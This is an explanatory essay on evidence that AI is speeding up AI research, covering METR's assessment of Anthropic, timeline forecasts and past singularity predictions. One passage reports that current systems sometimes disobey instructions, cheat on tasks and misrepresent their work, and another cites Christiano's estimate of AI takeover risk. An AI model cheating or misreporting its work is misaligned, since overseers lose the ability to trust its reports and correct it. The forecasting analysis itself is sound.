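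A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to only the early models, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures, other fits predicted better than the single straight line. The best predictor across all three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The hyperbola was not the best predictor overall, but several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the data do not determine the growth rate.

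The date of a singularity depends heavily on which of these curves is right. Two straight lines would mean that the method changed once and progress then became steady again, while a hyperbola would mean that progress keeps speeding up further progress. A few years of data are not enough to distinguish them.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its results best. It allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Developers have not trained their models for such conditions, which may explain the lack of acceleration. Another reason could be that the data include only about a year of models from before the change. The other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where models can learn from answers that a computer checks. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

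### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Publicly available tests cover neither the models that companies have not released nor the reasons progress is fast or slow. METR got a view of both for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published on 5 November.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), between 12 August and 29 October the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

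METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered values near 1.3 or 3 times as fast plausible. The main public evidence for this speedup is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measurement | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Range |
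|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, making the company's speedup look larger than it was. In that case, the acceleration is modest. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's figure the better guide to real ability.

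Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

The claim "twice as fast" also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. An index of this kind can rank models reliably even if that isn't true, and Fithian found that it isn't true of time horizons over part of their range. Anthropic's tests are also close to saturation, as METR acknowledges.

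METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about two thirds faster. METR thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not produce it. That weakens Todd's suggestion, which seemed plausible in the spring, that Anthropic might have trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of computing power that it could not keep increasing.

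A doubling would not by itself lead to an explosion, because progress would stay at the higher pace if AI kept helping researchers only as much as it does now. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

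Readers cannot check that finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and METR reports that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about them.

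The public therefore has to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR disclosed several facts that bear on how much trust it deserves. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that criticising redactions might cost it access to companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry to slow down.

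In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic called it plausible that it had already passed that factor. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

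METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold at exactly 2 can't separate 1.97 from 2, because the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

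### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation, and Chan and colleagues cite two of them. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

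The second figure is closer to what the feedback loop requires, because a model can write nearly all the code while a person still decides what to build, what to test and whether the result is good. Even so, 26% of the work may account for less than 26% of the value, since companies probably automate the easiest work first.

Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and lead author of the time-horizon paper, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. For example, in a common formula where code and other work contribute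 equally to output, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about code quality is the weak point, because AI systems often write longer code than people do.

Staff surveys gave higher numbers than outside estimates. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Opus 4.6 multiplied their productivity by a median of 2, and Mythos by an average of 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true multiplier at about 1.6. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs. Anthropic estimates that even a fourfold gain would less than double the overall pace of progress.

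There is good reason to discount people's estimates of their own speed. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). According to Todd, programmers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR (2026) gave little weight to the survey in Anthropic's February risk report because such self-reports are unreliable, the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

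METR tried to repeat the trial with better tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the people AI helped least, which would make the measured benefit too low. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how much time they had spent on each task. Becker and colleagues concluded that the data were unreliable. The refusals suggest that the tools had become more useful, or at least that programmers believed they had.

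OpenAI and Google have described their use of AI mostly in words rather than numbers. OpenAI reported that practically all parts of the company used AI, with agents helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reported that its people used AI in almost all work that involved writing code, designing systems or coming up with research ideas. These reports show how widely the companies use AI, but not how much faster it makes their work.

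### Choosing experiments

Even with AI writing the code, research could still depend on people's judgement about what to try. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

AI systems working on their own have also produced better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. In an early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

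Better choices of experiment would ease any shortage of computing power, because a researcher who needs half as much computation for the same finding has in effect twice as many chips. But these results come from tasks that someone could score, and they don't measure the judgement needed to decide which questions a company should study over the next year.

### Mathematics in 2026

Open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science are a harder test than any benchmark, because nobody knows the answers in advance. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and an internal Anthropic model supplied the proof behind faster methods for two basic computing tasks. AI systems found results that specialists had not, which is evidence of superhuman ability in one domain.

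Successes alone do not show how often the same systems fail. However, a company can run thousands of copies at once and discard the failed attempts, which would resemble Vinge's weak superhumanity. Chan and colleagues think AI could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally.

### Work that no program can grade

A proof checker can confirm a proof in minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

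These failures are relevant to the feedback loop because designing good tests is part of AI research. In another example, Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to step in.

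The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the time-horizon chart is misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons at 80% reliability. He compared these with the lengths of task that the same models completed 80% of the time in real work, using figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes.

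The gap is large, but its size depends heavily on the 80% standard. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the requests people make at work were impossible, perhaps because they were confused or the data did not exist, a model with a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.6 would have its 80% horizon fall from an hour to about four minutes, with no change in its ability. Impossible tasks can less easily explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has not published equivalent data.

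Researchers therefore don't yet know whether gains at well-specified tasks will carry over to general intelligence, though many expect them to. They think a model that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to continue for several months, because the skills are the same. A reader of Todd replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can build a large feature alone isn't necessarily ready to direct a project of a million lines, which takes a sense of what will matter years later.

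The loop might start without general intelligence. Systems that were superhuman only at checkable work could still improve the next generation, and might eventually find a way to train judgement too. But METR's evaluators doubted that AI could yet make major contributions to model training on its own, and the failed test designs suggest one skill it lacks.

METR's first results on the judgement tasks show how well models perform, but not how fast they are improving. In 2023 GPT-4's horizon on software tasks was under four minutes, and nobody could have told from that number alone how long it would take models to reach a horizon of a working day. If the next few generations of models score no better at designing tests while their software horizons keep doubling, the case for a separate, slower-growing skill will be much stronger.

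## Forecasts made in late 2026 and the case for later dates

Within two weeks of METR's assessment of Anthropic, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier, some by years. Others read the same assessment and still expected later dates. Most of them accept that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. They disagree about the cause, and about whether faster AI research leads quickly to a mind greater than any human's.

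### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. On 10 November 2026 it published new dates for two milestones, a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. The group requires a superhuman AI researcher to be able to do all the programming for a leading AI project and to match a top human team's judgement in choosing research directions, designing experiments and interpreting the results, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues describe top-expert-dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work.

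They first estimated that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical pace, based on METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The result surprised them because in August even their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

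| Method | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress until AI chooses experiments as well as the best researchers | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing speed-up that each extra point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and how independently | Late 2027 |
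| Staff reports | Extends employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that software alone can cause an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | Keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further. It still gives a date in 2027, because that pace is already well above the historical one. Only one of its two dates accounts for uncertainty in the parameters.

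The filtered model gives the earliest date. The group's full model simulates AI development many times, each time with different values for the unknown quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept those values and discarded the simulations that did not match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of the rest, a superhuman AI researcher exists by February 2027. Most of these simulations start from an AI that could already choose experiments as well as a typical researcher by September 2026, and they include the further acceleration that automation would bring. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because the effect of AI must then have grown more slowly between May and November than it does in most of the simulations.

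February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates because the filter treats METR's guess as a measurement and selects simulations from the far tail of a model that had just failed to predict the present. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain that failure but reached no firm conclusion. According to 凤凰网, they also acknowledge that the public evidence for the figure of 1.7 is much weaker than the evidence that test scores are rising 1.9 times as fast.

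The simple extrapolations avoid the filter, but they share much of the same data, most of which come from one company over about a year. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be.

Every author expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

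Both forecasts assume no substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. The forecasters want that assumption to prove false, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Altman has also asked for limits on self-improving AI. Suppose a forecaster gives top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance before 2028 if nobody slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 35%. The chance of a slowdown is harder to estimate than the rest of the forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who predicted AI's abilities well have a much worse record on politics, which now matters more to how AI develops.

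### How far the group's dates have moved

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

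Kokotajlo's own forecasts then moved both earlier and later. Some are for an easier milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, median 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
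| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

Newspapers covered the later dates of early 2026 as a retreat. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this coverage contained substantial errors. By April the dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited METR's revised time horizons and the results of newer models as reasons. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of the tasks that an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one.

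In August the group added a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this factor the uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extend the part above 1 and assume that it grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 was required. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the date is November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, which is at the upper end of what METR had measured in its trial, the date is May 2029. A large error in the August uplift therefore moves the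 date by about a year. The group's other methods gave similar dates.

Lifland's forecast changed more than Kokotajlo's. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take until October 2070 or later. Halstead's median was January 2029. In November, both expected the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. Lifland's date therefore moved earlier by more than two years in under three months, and METR's report was the biggest reason.

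AI was behind the scenario for most of this time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's final year would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the scenario doesn't have AI speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 until around April 2027, so by METR's estimate AI's contribution to its own development is about five months ahead of the scenario.

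### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050 when she wrote her biological-anchors report, but on 6 November she published a much more urgent piece. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted report.

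Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If each contributed half of past progress, and training runs keep growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If software contributed two thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Improving software takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple formula where the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress with the same computing power requires four times the labour.

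Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift is around 10. Anthropic's employees had informally reported an uplift of 12.

The equation treats each researcher as living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and she warns against picturing this as a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. If better models help even more and the effect compounds, what she calls the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result extends a trend and is not an estimate of probability.

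Squaring makes the calculation very sensitive to the initial estimate. METR considered any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 plausible. If AI caused all of it and software supplied half of the old growth, those limits would imply uplifts of 2.6 and 25. An uplift of 2.6 would mean researchers have a very useful tool, while at 25 people would already be contributing only a small part of the research effort.

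### Christiano, Patel and other forecasters

In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues on its current course and nobody slows it (Patel, 2026). He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen.

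Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. The lower figure therefore allows for precautions, which he wants started immediately. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the laboratories' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now".

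Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI systems are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who uses AI every day in an ordinary job and sees nothing like what he predicts. Patel agrees that GPT-6 could not automate all office work. But his date depends on future systems gaining the learning abilities that current ones lack, so the reader's experience is only limited evidence against it.

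Other forecasters who take an early date seriously still consider the AI Futures Project too confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, even though small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date.

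Patel also brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year.

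A 20% chance within about two years is still substantial, and both men agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely. Erdil's two dates also show how much a forecast depends on the milestone chosen. Someone can think it quite possible that AI will outdo every expert by the end of 2028 and still expect full automation of work to take until 2040.

### What company heads have predicted

According to *AI 2027*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted by April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years, or by about spring 2030. Such a system might only match human intelligence, which is just short of Vinge's threshold.

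Anthropic has made a more specific prediction, that "powerful AI" will exist by early 2027, which was only months away in December 2026. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which would satisfy the first half of Vinge's definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date but considers the prediction unlikely. It also criticizes the company for making no predictions about the stages before powerful AI, which would have let people check its progress.

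Company heads and their researchers have a financial interest in early dates, but in the past eighteen months the company heads have been only a little too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done well to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, which nobody has tested, "within five years" in 2025 would mean between 2030 and 2040.

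### Why faster AI research might not be enough

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely supported its findings, but later became uneasy with his conclusions. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms top experts, a lower bar than the word usually implies.

His first objection is that METR studied how quickly AI research is becoming automated, not whether automated research can produce AI that outdoes experts at everything else. The AI Futures Project's model treats top-expert-dominating AI as simply the next stage of AI research. People who expect later dates usually dispute this step. They think an AI company would still lack data on work it cannot easily observe or grade, however good its automated researchers were. Tadepalli finds this plausible but has not studied it enough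 to take a firm position.

This disagreement is the most important one for Vinge's event, because a superhuman AI researcher might be mediocre outside its own field. Mowshowitz argues that such a system could be used to build better AI, so the broader milestone would follow quickly. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could end up with abilities that people had very little chance of competing with. Neither argument is based on a measurement. The closest evidence is METR's first tests of judgement, on which models did poorly. These results support Tadepalli, but they come from 2026 models, before any superhuman researcher has tried to improve models' judgement.

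Even people who expect AGI soon disagree about how far AI will then advance. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates how long it will take to get from AGI to an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that it will take under two years, 50% under ten and 75% under fifty. That milestone is far beyond Vinge's threshold, so a long wait for it would not rule out an early Singularity.

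Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but not growth in the computing power used for experiments. If researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their ideas, so he thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic's experimental computing power has grown faster than its earlier trend. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helps no more than before.

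His third objection concerns the reported uplift of 12, which came from informal polls that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji reactions. Tadepalli calculates that, under his assumptions, even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than give up the best AI models. The first figure makes sense if a sevenfold speed-up is worth having 7², or 49, times as many researchers, since losing 98% of them would leave about one in 49. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both statements. He adds that people might happily say they were 12 times as productive but would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive.

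OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of the computing power or 40% of the staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. He thinks the true figure is higher, but not by much.

Cotra's calculation contains a partial reply. She accepts that no amount of hiring could match the uplift she infers. If extra researchers add little because they duplicate one another's work, losing most of them would also slow progress only a little, and a figure like 98% is less absurd than it sounds. OpenAI's question also excluded any help from GPT-5.2, and it concerned a different company. But OpenAI's researchers had to compare AI with resources they would hate to lose, which is a better test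 than asking them how much faster they feel they work.

Multiplying Tadepalli's two figures, 1.24 from experiments and about 1.11 from AI, gives an acceleration of roughly 1.4. That matches METR's figure for models from all developers but is well below the 1.9 METR measured at Anthropic. His two factors are enough to explain the acceleration if 1.4 is closer to the truth, but if 1.9 is right, AI is probably helping more than OpenAI's survey suggests.

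His objection weakens the filtered model most, because that model assumes AI caused the acceleration. The research-taste method is less affected because it only requires the recent pace to continue, but whether it can continue depends on what caused it. For example, a company that sped up its research by moving chips from other uses to experiments can do so only until it has no more chips to move.

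Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. He had stopped seeing the company as a contender because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic, with better internal models, would pull steadily further ahead. Then its new Gemini models did extremely well on benchmarks, although its reported figures on research automation were closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If help from AI decided the race, a company with weaker internal models should not have caught up. Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind is probably still behind on unreleased models, so the recovery shows only that the leaders' advantage is not yet impossible to overcome.

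### Accepting the direction but doubting the speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. He points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed. He accepts the directions, but he expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual than believers in an early date do.

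One of Williams's general reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability and require very good evidence. One reply is that the evidence has been accumulating. Williams himself mentions that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, perhaps the most important advance in mathematics in a century. The low starting probability also applies most clearly to his third claim, and a greater mind could exist before the world had changed much.

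Williams grants that he knows of no decisive argument for scepticism. He concludes that sceptics must allow that the early dates may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Williams counts Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades as well, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and users want proof of safety.

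This argument is strong when applied to the economy but weaker against an early date for Vinge's event. Self-improvement depends mostly on a few AI companies, which can use a new model to help develop the next one long before a hospital or bank has approved it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a more directly relevant argument, that in most real work, unlike chess, people with good tools are already close to the best possible performance. Much of the remaining error in election forecasting, for example, comes from chance, so they predicted that AI would not do much better at it than trained people. If most fields are like this, a greater-than-human mind would have only a modest advantage in them. The mathematical results of 2026 show that at least one difficult field had a great deal of room above the human level, but they do not show whether politics, business or persuasion do too.

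### The forecasts compared

The last column of the table shows whether each milestone would amount to the first half of Vinge's event, the creation of a greater-than-human mind. None of these forecasts gives a date for the second half.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions | Vinge's event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | No, comes before it |
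| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Yes, nearly the same threshold |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments limit progress | No, comes before it |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year of November 2026, by naive extrapolation | The acceleration compounds | Yes, and beyond it |
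| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year of November 2026 | Current course, no slowing | Yes, and beyond it |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | None stated | Yes, and beyond it |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Through an intelligence explosion | Yes |
| Erdil, to Patel | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Through an intelligence explosion | Yes |
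| Erdil, to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated | Could come well after it |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | None stated | Yes |
| Heads of three AI companies, by April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | None stated | Just short of it |
| Tadepalli | Top-expert-dominating AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 | None stated | Yes, nearly the same threshold |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation of the economy | Decades | AI spreads like earlier technologies | No, an effect on society |

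## How past predictions of the singularity have fared

Well-informed people expected machines to overtake humans soon long before the forecasters of late 2026 did. Charles Platt complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and there were many examples. In 1950 Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a list of dated forecasts, includes a 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. None of these three predictions came true by its date.

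Good's failure is the most forgivable because he called his date only "more probable than not", and someone who says that can expect to be wrong up to half the time. Simon did not qualify his prediction in this way. Vinge quoted Good's date seven years before it passed, but his own predicted range began in 2005, so he evidently thought Good's date was too early.

Some of Vinge's followers made more exact predictions. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) reports that Vinge, in a February 1995 talk, mentioned the 2014 Club, whose members expected the Singularity on 13 May 2014. Another enthusiast, Daniel Clemmensen, thought that people and computers linked by the Internet might reach a critical mass around 2006 and start redesigning themselves. Both dates passed without the predicted event, as did von Foerster's in November 2026.

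Failed predictions of the singularity are better evidence about the people who made them than about when it will happen. If someone creates a greater-than-human mind in 2029, every earlier predicted date will have been wrong, and the list of failures in 2028 will be the same as if the event were a century away.

### Just inside a lifetime

Perhaps people choose dates that would let them live to see the event. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk in Austria, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared the dates people had publicly predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case.

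Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge in 1995, gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find and compared them with the predictors' birth dates. He reported in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, that half of the predictors expected the singularity before their own deaths. He proposed a law that most of the favourable predictions about future technology give a date within the predictor's lifetime, and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same tendency.

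Kelly's data give the law little support, because he assumed that everyone would live to 100. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so he would live to see his predicted singularity with a lifespan of 100 but not with one of 80. The chart also reduced wide ranges to single years, listing Nick Bostrom under 2004 although he had spread his probability across the whole century. Kelly also offered a less selfish explanation for the law, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after they die, so they place whatever they can imagine before then.

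In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on a larger collection of predictions. Two other researchers had gathered 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

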